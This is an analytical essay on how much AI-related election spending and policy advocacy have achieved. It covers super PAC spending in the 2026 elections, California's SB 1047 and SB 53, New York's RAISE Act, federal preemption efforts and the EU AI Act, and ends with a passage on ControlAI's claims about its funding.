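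The effect of advertising was two to four times larger in races for governor and Congress than in presidential races, and 10 to 19 times larger in other statewide races. Sides and his co-authors attribute this to persuasion, because voters know less about these candidates and hold weaker opinions of them. Spenkuch and Toniatti instead concluded that advertising changes which party's supporters turn out. The difference matters in a primary, where most voters support the same party, because an advertisement that only brings out a party's supporters does little to help one of its candidates against another.

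Visits, phone calls and mail look even weaker. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on campaign contact and found an average effect of zero on voters' choices in general elections. Early contact changed some minds, but the effect faded before election day. Contact also worked when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the other side invested heavily in finding voters who could be won over on it. Experiments like these can't easily distinguish an average effect of zero from one of a few tenths of a point, so the finding does not contradict the research on television.

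A few tenths of a point of vote share matter much more in a close race than in a lopsided one. Suppose a television spot costs $1,000, so that $1 million buys a lead of 1,000 spots in a House race and adds 0.6 points to a candidate's vote share, and that forecasts of the vote share are typically off by about four points. The extra 0.6 points then raise the chance of winning by about 6 percentage points for a candidate forecast to get 50% of the vote, but by only about 0.3 percentage points for one forecast to get 60%.

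### What companies gained after Citizens United

In January 2010 the Supreme Court ruled in Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission that governments could not ban companies and unions from spending independently on elections. About half the states had such bans, so the ruling changed the law only in those states. Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams used this natural experiment in a 2016 study of state house elections. They found that the ruling raised Republican candidates' chance of winning by about 4 percentage points overall, and by 10 or more in several states.

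The effect is large, and it occurred in obscure races, where money should matter most. But the states with bans included Michigan, Ohio and Wisconsin, where Republicans did very well in 2010 for reasons that may have had little to do with the ruling. The study also measures the effect of allowing the spending, so it gives no return per dollar.

Donors may not gain much when their candidates win. In 2020 Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch compared companies whose favoured candidates had barely won with companies whose candidates had barely lost, a difference that is close to random. They found no sign that the companies gained financially from their candidates' victories. Political money could still be useful, because a company may get the same hearing whichever candidate wins. The study also concerns gifts from company PACs, which can give a candidate at most $5,000 per election,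 while a super PAC can spend a thousand times as much.

### Why primaries are cheaper

Party loyalty decides most votes in a general election. In a primary, voters can't choose by party and often know little about the candidates, and far fewer people vote. If $1 million wins over 1,000 people, it moves a primary with 60,000 voters by 1.7 points and a general election with 330,000 voters by 0.3 points.

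One donor can also supply much of the advertising. American Mission, an AI super PAC, spent about $747,000 supporting Gober, a Texas Republican, in a crowded House primary. That was nearly half of all advertising for him, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober won the nomination. In North Carolina, the Democratic representative Valerie Foushee led her primary by just over 1,000 votes after another AI super PAC network, Public First, spent $1.6 million there, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Assuming the final margin was similar, the money decided the race if it switched one vote for every $3,200.

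Large spenders also lose primaries. AI and cryptocurrency groups "spent big and lost often" in Illinois in March 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, spent $10.3 million there trying to stop Juliana Stratton, who won the Democratic Senate nomination and then the seat. Across all competitive primaries, crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million, including $30.8 million on the winning side, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). That is 64%, somewhat better than the 50% expected by chance if every race had two equally matched sides.

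### Two AI networks in the 2026 midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First's affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action.

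The networks are not simply for and against regulation. Leading the Future supports New York's AI safety law in its final form, and the head of Public First Action accepts that a thorough federal law could preempt state ones, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

Anthropic barred the use of its first $20 million for elections, CNBC reported. Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to the network's Democratic super PAC in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, but that money could have come from its other donors. If Anthropic's gift paid for public education that those donors would otherwise have funded, it freed their money for elections. A grant restriction changes what the recipient does only if the recipient would have spent less on the permitted activity without the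 grant.

The side favouring stronger rules spent more, although Leading the Future had raised more. Using a campaign finance tracker from the publication Transformer, Gage counts $44.4 million from groups for stronger safeguards, including some outside the Public First network, and $27.9 million from Leading the Future's side. The combined $72.3 million is less than Stan's total, perhaps because the trackers classify groups differently. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, and it finished the election with just over $20 million unspent. Some of the rest went to state races and issue advertising, which these totals leave out.

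| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Primaries by July 2026 | 25 of 28 backed candidates won; 1 lost and 2 had yet to vote | 10 of 11 won |
| Competitive races in November | Lost all three | Democrats won; Republicans mostly lost |

### New York's 12th District

The two networks fought each other most directly in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, while Public First and its allies supported him. Based on figures in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), 42% of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all primaries went to this race.

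Bores came second. The winner, Micah Lasher, got 39% of the vote and promised to pursue the same AI agenda (Rogelberg, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, 2026). Lasher had co-sponsored the same state law, but the industry had not attacked him (WYSU, *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, 2026).

Reports of the total spent range from $21.3 million to more than $29 million.

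| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | Total | Whose money it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge | – | – | $21.3M | The two networks |
| Stan | about $15M | more than $8.1M | about $23M | The two networks |
| Rogelberg | $19M | $8M | $27M | The two networks and allied groups |
| WYSU | – | – | more than $29M | All AI and tech groups |

The $15 million and $19 million figures differ mostly because only the higher one includes the $3.3 million that You Can Push Back, a super PAC started by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, spent supporting Bores. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) also reports nearly $19 million, from three groups.

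If a candidate's chance of winning equalled the supporting side's share of the money, $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him would have given him a 70% chance. But Michael Bloomberg also put $10 million behind Lasher, his former aide, and counting that as money against Bores lowers the chance to 51%. Rogelberg reports that observers expected Lasher to win anyway. No one knows how Bores would have done without the AI money, and the attacks may have helped him. According to WYSU, the advertising mostly raised his profile in a crowded field.

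The result made little difference to AI policy because Bores and Lasher both supported stricter rules. Even if the $19 million had changed the winner, it would only have replaced one supporter of regulation with another, though Bores might have brought more expertise and energy, since he had made AI a central cause. Leading the Future also got little for its $8 million, unless it cared mainly about the effect on other politicians watching the race.

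### South Carolina and the Democratic wave

Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive general election. Stan reports that the network spent $4.8 million. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts AI money for Graham at nearly $4.1 million across the primary runoff and the general election, and Gage finds $3.2 million in federal election records. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

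The nickname suggests that industry money can have a negative return, which the contest models do not allow for. On the same day, voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Kalla and Broockman's exception for unusually unpopular positions may apply here, since opponents can tell voters about a candidate's link to an unpopular industry. In North Carolina's 1st District, opponents ran an advertisement attacking the Republican Laurie Buckhout for her support from an AI super PAC, according to Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026). Leading the Future had spent $509,000 helping Buckhout win the primary. Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers and teachers' unions support, then spent $612,000 against her, and she lost.

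But Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that day, and many Republicans lost in races with no AI money. Public First's record shows how much party mattered. Gage names four Democrats whom the network backed, and all four won. Of the five Republicans she names, only Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won, though the network's message about AI safety was the same in both parties. Some of these Republicans had already won the primaries in which the network spent its money, so their defeats in November are little evidence of whether that money worked.

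Every candidate targeted by Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together lost. The groups had 11 targets between them but shared one, so this was ten people, nine of them Republicans. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. The wave can't explain why the tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, lost, because he is a Democrat, but one race is too few to show that the spending caused his defeat.

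### Why win rates mislead

Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races (92%) in 2026. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to the losing side.

A group can get a high win rate without affecting any race. In 2024 the crypto advocacy group Stand With Crypto endorsed 39 candidates, of whom 27 had at least a 90% chance of winning and another five had at least 75%, according to White. Suppose the 27 had a 95% chance on average, the five 82% and the other seven 50%. The group could then have expected about 33 winners, or 85%, without spending anything. Only the difference between the actual win rate and that baseline could be due to the money.

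White's *Election results* reports that crypto and AI groups achieved their goals in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats (91%), but that 28% of their $133.8 million went to the losing side. Their success rate was lower by dollars than by seats because they spent small sums on many safe candidates and large sums on a few hard races.

Giving to safe candidates can still be rational if the donor wants to reward an ally or get meetings later, which is closer to lobbying than to campaigning. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge found that, up to late October, the AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. By the earlier arithmetic, $1 million spent on a candidate with a 60% forecast raises the chance of an extra seat by a twentieth as much as it would in an even race.

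The competitive races are a fairer test, but 18 races are too few to detect a modest effect. Ten wins is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 34% to 75%, so the results can't show whether spending raised or lowered a candidate's chances by 6 points. A better evaluation would measure the difference between each candidate's vote share and a forecast made before the money arrived, then compare it with the same difference in similar races where no money was spent.

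Ohio comes closer to a repeated trial, because crypto groups spent against the same Senate candidate twice. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40.1 million to help the Republican Bernie Moreno beat Senator Sherrod Brown, according to The Nation (2026), and claimed credit for the result. In 2026 crypto groups spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, and Brown won. The difference was probably the national mood. In 2024 Brown lost by less than four points while Donald Trump carried the state by 11, so Brown did much better than his party's presidential candidate even with $40 million spent against him.

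The $64 million also shows how quickly returns must fall. At $1,000 a spot and 0.4 points per 1,000 spots, the low end of the estimate for congressional races, that money would have moved the vote by more than 25 points, which is implausibly large. Ohio airtime probably costs more, Brown's supporters bought advertising too, and viewers who have seen an advertisement 50 times learn little from seeing it again. The first $1 million spent in a neglected primary probably has far more effect than the last $1 million of $64 million spent in a famous Senate race.

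### Crypto money and the stablecoin law

Fairshake's 2024 campaign became the model for AI donors. CNBC reports that the group put $200 million into those elections and describes a stablecoin law as the result. Congress passed that law, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025. It set federal rules for companies that issue stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. If the money caused the law, crypto donors paid $200 million for it.

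It is hard to credit the bill's passage to the winners Fairshake backed. The Senate passed it by 68 votes to 30, eight votes more than the 60 needed to end debate, so it would still have passed if Brown had kept the Ohio seat and voted no. Republicans had also won the presidency and both chambers, and President Trump wanted the bill. The Republican majority would have taken the Banking Committee's chair from Brown even if he had been re-elected.

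If Fairshake's spending affected the final bill, it must have done so mainly by influencing lawmakers it did not put in office. Eighteen Democratic senators voted for the bill. Some may have feared an attack like the one on Brown, but others had supported crypto legislation for years or wanted to regulate a market that was growing anyway. In May 2024, six months before Brown's defeat, 71 House Democrats voted for a broader crypto bill. Fear may have influenced those votes too, because Fairshake had already spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat who lost a Senate primary in California that March. But much of the Democratic support came before the campaign against Brown.

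Crypto was also an easier subject than AI is now. Few people based their vote on it, and the super PACs' advertisements avoided mentioning it (Fortune, 2024). A senator could support the industry without most voters noticing. AI has become more prominent, though polls differ on how much. A Blue Rose Research survey ranked it 29th of 39 issues in importance, Rogelberg reported in June. In an NBC exit poll in November, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. An issue usually looks less important when it is ranked against others than when voters are asked about it directly.

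### Does the threat matter more than the seats?

Helping a candidate win is an expensive way to change a law. In the example of the even House race, $1 million raises a candidate's chance of winning by 6 percentage points. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the two candidates would vote differently on an AI bill, and a one in 400 chance that the bill reaches the floor and a single vote decides it, in line with the odds in the invented grant at the start. Multiplying these gives the money about a one in 22,000 chance of changing the law. A new member can vote on other bills and may stay for decades, so the full return is higher, but it would have to be many times higher to compete with the better estimates for lobbying.

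Deterrence could have a much larger effect, because hundreds of lawmakers can learn from one attack. Suppose an $8 million campaign frightens one member of Congress into changing their vote on the bill. That vote has a one in 400 chance of changing the law, about seven times the chance from spending the same money in even races. If the campaign frightens five members, the chance is about 35 times as high as from even races. The campaign might achieve this even if its target wins, as long as other lawmakers think the attack was damaging enough that they want to avoid one.

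People on several sides of the fight believe the money influences politicians outside the races where it is spent. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the AI super PACs are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". White told WYSU that one junior member would have little influence on AI law, and that the groups mainly want to send a message to candidates. Al Green, a long-serving Texas Democrat, lost his seat after a crypto super PAC spent nearly $5 million to unseat him, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026). But his opponent was also a sitting member of Congress, so one of them had to lose.

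Candidates' behaviour in 2026 is mostly evidence against deterrence. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, counted 136 federal and governors' races in which Democrats and their allies ran advertising about holding the industry to account. It found only two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. These candidates evidently did not think criticising the industry was too risky. However, Tech Oversight is an interested party, and many of the advertisements concerned data centres or the cost of living. A challenger who attacks technology companies on television also has less to lose than a committee member deciding whether to sponsor a bill that a super PAC opposes.

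The threat also brought in money from the other side. Public First began a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it, and its side outspent Leading the Future's by about 60% in these elections. A legislator who watched the New York primary would have learned that sponsoring an AI safety law can attract $8 million in attacks and $19 million in support. For funders who favour regulation, offsetting the threat may be worth more than winning the seat. But legislators will believe the promise of support only if the group keeps spending, and it could not often spend $19 million on a race.

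How much lawmakers fear election spending also depends on whether past spending worked. White argues that much of Fairshake's influence came from lawmakers' fear, and that Brown's return gives them less reason to be afraid. Stan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future says it is preparing for 2028, and its unspent $20 million could still worry a lawmaker facing a primary.

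Researchers could test whether fear of super PAC attacks drives votes by comparing retiring lawmakers with similar members who are running again. If it does, the retiring members should vote for AI regulation more often, and the gap should grow after a well-known attack. The comparison requires enough recorded votes on AI, and Congress has so far held few.

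## AI bills so far: what advocacy can be credited with

Congress and the states have passed too few AI safety laws to support the kind of statistical analysis that Baumgartner's team and Kang used. When political scientists have only a handful of cases, they often use process tracing. For each possible cause of an outcome, they list the evidence they would expect to find if it had been at work and if it had not, then check which evidence exists. For an advocacy campaign, the list might look like this.

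| Where to look | If the campaign mattered | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Lawmakers change the text or their position soon after the group presses them | The change came first, or followed an election, scandal or lawsuit |
| Wording | New text matches what the group asked for | New text matches another source, such as an expert report |
| The deciding official | Was undecided, and responded to the group | Had already decided, or had other reasons |
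| Similar bills | Bills without a campaign did worse | Bills without a campaign did as well |

Evidence that a campaign changed a law is stronger if it would be unlikely to appear when the campaign made no difference. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that a group changed a law, and the group then claims credit. If groups claim credit 95% of the time when they mattered and 80% of the time when they did not, the funder should raise that estimate only to 54%. Suppose instead that the legislature's own staff write that lawmakers cut a clause to satisfy the group. If staff write this 60% of the time when the group caused the cut and 5% of the time when it did not, the funder should raise the estimate from 50% to 92%.

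### SB 1047: vetoed in 2024

California's SB 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have required safety tests and a shutdown capability for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its official co-sponsors, the outside groups that promoted it, were the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice and the progressive nonprofit Economic Security California Action. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, Economic Security California Action wanted a public computing cluster, and the bill combined this goal with the safety agenda.

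Google, Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. In all, more than 150 organisations and individuals opposed it, outnumbering its supporters by more than three to one, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*.

Nobody has published a total for what either side spent on the bill, and the state's disclosure reports do not give one. CalMatters (2025) found that groups spent a record $540 million lobbying California's government in 2024, but that figure covers every subject. Google spent $10.7 million from July to September, its most in any quarter in the state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024). But LAist reported that millions of that went to groups advertising against bills that would have made technology platforms support journalism.

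Opponents clearly influenced the bill's text. In August 2024 Wiener removed a planned state oversight division, limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the looser "reasonable care". Calvin, writing for a co-sponsor in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, said the changes followed conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. Anthropic, which had worked on the amendments, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The changes did not win over Google, Meta or OpenAI, and none became law because Newsom vetoed the bill.

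The effect on passage is harder to judge. The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9, despite the opposition. The Assembly vote was five short of the two thirds needed to override a veto, and California's legislators had not overridden one in more than 40 years, so the decision was Newsom's. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models whether or not they were used in risky settings. Astral Codex Ten dismissed this as a pretext, arguing that nobody had been asking for stricter rules on small models.

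Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) describes heavy pressure on Newsom over SB 1047. Opponents hired lobbying firms with ties to him, the investor Ron Conway had long supported him, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, spoke out against the bill. But the article calls the veto one of Newsom's least surprising moves of the year. He had already rejected limits on self-driving trucks, and the state depended on tax revenue from the technology industry. If he would probably have vetoed the bill anyway, the industry's campaign that summer changed little. The relationships behind his views took years to build and would not appear in any account of spending on the bill.

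### SB 53: signed in 2025

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he promised to convene experts to advise on new rules. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener used their recommendations for SB 53. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect some whistleblowers.

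Here the evidence on content is close to the invented staff memo. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that an Assembly committee added a requirement for independent audits in July despite the industry's objections. Wiener removed it in early September. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists 13 ways he narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Among other changes, he cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

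It is less clear who asked for each change. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a co-sponsor, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team over whistleblowers and trade secrets. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and the Senate withheld records of direct communications with his office. He also told legislators that he had negotiated with "the administration", according to a hearing transcript published by CalMatters, so Newsom may have made some of the cuts a condition of signing. Dozens of lines changed between September 2 and September 5, too quickly for a public campaign to respond, so a funder who wanted to prevent the cuts would have needed someone in those talks.

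Companies' positions on SB 53 were also unclear. Politico's *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose the bill, while Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* places them among its most vocal opponents. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they signed a European code or an agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 contains a limited version of that idea, which lets a state office accept federal rules as a substitute if they are at least as strict. This is weak evidence of OpenAI's influence, because Anthropic and others also wanted consistent national rules.

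Spending figures don't show what advocacy achieved either. Meta spent at least $4.6 million lobbying state officials in 2025, Pasadena Now reported, but legislators considered more than 50 bills to regulate AI in that two-year session.

Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047 who had recently left the White House, gave SB 53 a 75% chance of becoming law that month, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. If he was right, everything supporters did in the last few weeks, including Anthropic's endorsement and a letter from more than 20 technology and youth safety groups, could together have added at most 25 percentage points to the bill's chances.

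The groups may deserve more credit for their 2024 campaign for SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. Without that bill there would probably have been no expert report, and SB 53 follows the report closely. This fits the finding of Baumgartner's team that some issues move only after four years of work. But Newsom had already ordered state agencies to study AI risks in September 2023, so California might have reached a modest disclosure law by another route.

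The law's effect on companies is also modest. Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. The law's main benefit is stopping companies from quietly abandoning those practices, and the size of that benefit depends on how many would otherwise have done so.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December. New York governors can sign a bill on the condition that legislators pass changes to it in the next session. OpenAI and the super PAC Leading the Future, which formed after the bill passed, lobbied Hochul to bring it into line with SB 53.

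The wording of Hochul's draft is strong evidence that this lobbying, or something else pushing the same way, had an effect. The draft she sent legislators replaced their whole bill with text "taken nearly verbatim" from SB 53, according to a City & State New York report cited by the San Francisco Public Press. The sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, resisted and won back part of what it had removed.

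| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | SB 53 as signed | RAISE Act after the deal with Hochul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $10M, then $30M for repeat violations | $1M | $1M, then $3M |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) | 72 hours |
| Main test for which developers are covered | $100M spent on computing | $500M in yearly revenue | $500M in yearly revenue |

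The San Francisco Public Press credits the sponsors with preserving stronger accountability than California's. That is true of the deadline and a new state oversight office, but the fines fell by 90%. Leading the Future now supports the final law, which suggests its side got much of what it wanted.

Hochul had her own reasons to prefer a common standard. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, noted that matching laws in two large states might be easier to defend against federal preemption. But as a result, Wiener's September concessions reached New York within three months. A change to the first state's text can affect several states, so an hour of advocacy is probably worth more there than in the states that copy it.

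### The federal bar on state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The technology industry had sought preemption, and Republican Senator Ted Cruz led the effort in the Senate. AI safety groups, child-safety groups, unions, musicians, 40 state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors opposed the ban. Spending on this provision can't be isolated because lobbyists for almost every industry were working on the same bill.

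On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The fight was closer than that margin suggests, since Cruz himself voted to remove it once he had lost. If all 47 Democrats were opposed, the ban's opponents needed only four Republicans. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions for children's safety and artists' rights, but withdrew her support a day later after objections from child-safety advocates and conservative activists. In her statement she raised concerns about children, creators and conservatives, not catastrophic risks from AI.

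The timing is good evidence that organised opposition changed the outcome, but not that AI safety groups did, because Blackburn's stated reasons match those of other groups, and the attorneys general and governors were protecting their own powers. The safety groups may have helped to alert and connect these allies. A funder would need dated emails or draft letters to check this.

House leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill later in 2025 but dropped it. President Trump then turned to executive power, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes. His order of December 11, 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules could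 override laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group unrelated to the Chicago energy institute with the same initials, objected at each step. This account gives no evidence that its objections stopped anything, although they may help a later lawsuit.

Colorado weakened its AI law in May 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled. The lawsuits may have prompted the change, but Governor Jared Polis had signed the original law reluctantly in 2024, so he may have needed little persuading.

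In Congress the preemption proposals have become narrower.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House tax and spending bill | Ten-year ban on enforcing most AI laws |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development, with regular audits of the largest developers |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | No new state duties for developers on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting |
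| November 2026 | Proposed revision of the FRONTIER Act | Stricter state laws survive |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the 2026 proposals. House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A narrower bill followed seven weeks later, as one would expect if the objections had influenced it. Trahan proposed the November change 16 days after Democrats won the House, and the election is the simpler explanation for it. Advocacy funding can be given some credit for that change only to the extent that it affected who won.

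Congress had not passed a preemption law by early December 2026. The delay has protected state laws, but it doesn't show that their defenders were effective, since most bills fail. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act is better documented than the American bills, because EU institutions publish or leak successive drafts and senior officials must list their meetings with lobbyists. The European Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, regulated uses of AI such as hiring and policing but had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build on. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, argued that year that the Act should cover them.

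The Council, which represents member governments, largely exempted general-purpose AI systems in its first draft, in November 2021. France, which chaired the Council next, proposed duties for them in 2022, and governments agreed on a version on December 6, 2022. The European Parliament added stricter rules in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed relying on codes of conduct instead. Under the compromise negotiators reached in December, all developers of general-purpose models must document them and respect copyright law, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

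Industry had far more access to officials than civil society did. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society groups. It also estimated that technology companies spent €113 million a year on EU lobbying of all kinds. In 2022 OpenAI argued to officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself high-risk, according to documents obtained by Time magazine. The final Act puts general-purpose models in a separate category from high-risk systems, which matches OpenAI's request, though many officials preferred this approach for their own reasons.

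ChatGPT made general-purpose AI famous, which can explain why Parliament went further in 2023, but not why the subject was already in the draft. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, six days before governments adopted a text they had been negotiating for months. The early advocates may therefore have had an effect, at a time when few lobbyists were paying attention and a small team could be heard. But academics and some officials had noticed the same gap, so we can only guess at the institute's share of the credit.

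It is similarly unclear how much lobbying contributed to the reversal by France and Germany. Mistral, a French AI company founded in 2023, lobbied against binding rules with the help of Cédric O, a former French digital minister. But both governments also wanted national AI champions and might have taken the same position without the lobbying. The Act would almost certainly have passed without any of these groups, so both sides' influence was on its content.

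### Causes other than advocacy

Public opinion alone can't explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed the next bill, since the public favoured regulation throughout. A poll whose wording both sides had agreed on found Californians in favour of SB 1047 by 62% to 25%, according to Astral Codex Ten. Opinion probably mattered more in the Senate in July 2025, when each member had to vote on the record and almost nobody wanted to defend the ban.

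Newsom's political ambitions are a popular explanation for both his veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53. Catie Stewart, a former aide to Wiener, told Politico in 2024 that angering technology donors is frightening for anyone considering a run for president. A year later, Politico suggested that signing SB 53 could help distinguish him from Trump. Because his ambitions could explain either decision equally well, they don't help predict which one he would make. The bill, however, clearly changed between the two years. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's liability for catastrophic harm and followed a report that Newsom had commissioned, and the largest companies fought it less openly.

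Incidents can prompt lawmakers to act quickly. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a Democratic member of Congress sought to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). No comparable incident preceded SB 53, so a law can pass without one.

Nearly every case involved allies with other motives, and their value to a funder depends on who recruited them. For SB 1047, Encode recruited more than 100 members of SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, according to a critic quoted by Astral Codex Ten. Advocacy seems to have enlarged that coalition, but the bill still failed. In the fight over the federal ban, attorneys general and child-safety groups had reasons to act whether or not AI safety groups existed. The safety groups' side won, but the safety groups probably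 contributed less to that result.

### What five cases can say about the next dollar

Advocates on both sides claim credit for these laws. Encode said it was "incredibly proud" of its work on SB 53, and Anthropic said it had helped bring industry to the table. Both claims may be accurate, but they are about what a whole campaign achieved, not what its last $1 million added. Since no one knows what either side spent on any of these bills, we can't compare the results of a $2 million campaign with those of a $3 million one.

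Five cases are also too few to estimate how often advocacy for stronger rules is decisive. If it was decisive in two of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The cases are not independent either, since SB 53 grew out of SB 1047 and Hochul's draft copied SB 53.

The cases do suggest where extra funding might matter. The best-documented effects are on the wording of bills, and they came when a few people negotiated with a bill's author or a governor's office. An experienced negotiator already trusted by those offices might have kept the audits in SB 53. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite an open letter supporting it from more than 125 entertainers (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The Center for AI Policy, a small lobbying group, hoped that SB 1047 would push Congress to act, but the state bills seem to have influenced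 other states more than Congress.

Studying only famous fights makes success look more common than it is. Suppose supporters back 50 bills in a session, five become law, and journalists write up those five and one dramatic defeat. Readers see a success rate of 83% when the true rate is 10%. Among the less famous defeats, California legislators in 2024 shelved a bill against discrimination by AI systems, which nearly 100 companies had opposed, KQED reported. A bill to fine social media companies for harming children won unanimous votes, but its author abandoned it because of amendments close to Meta's recommendations. A year later the industry blocked bills on data centres' energy use, which Wu (2025), in *Lawmakers Eye 2026 for AI Data Center Bills*, describes as one of its biggest wins of the session.

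The bias can also run the other way, because evidence from famous fights may lead us to underestimate what money can do. Governors, members of Congress, film stars and reporters all took part in the fight over SB 1047, so another lobbyist on either side made little difference. In the contest model, $1 million moved an obscure clause about 35 times as much as it moved a prominent bill. If that is roughly right, the best opportunities for both funders and industry are among little-known bills. The shelving of the three California bills is what one would expect if industry had already found those opportunities.

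## Testing claims that AI policy groups can grow

Most AI policy groups tell donors that they could use far more money than they have. These scalability claims are forecasts of marginal returns, but few groups put numbers on them. One that did is ControlAI, a campaign group founded in 2023 that wants an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly every mental task. In 2026 it estimated that a budget of about $50 million a year would give it roughly a 10% chance of securing a ban in the next few years, and that $500 million a year would raise the chance to about 30%.

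### What the numbers imply

ControlAI's figures imply that, if the group has no chance of success without money, the first $50 million a year buys ten percentage points at $5 million each. The next $450 million a year buys 20 more points at $22.5 million each, which is 4.5 times as much per point. If the campaign took three years, a point would cost $15 million at first and $67.5 million later.

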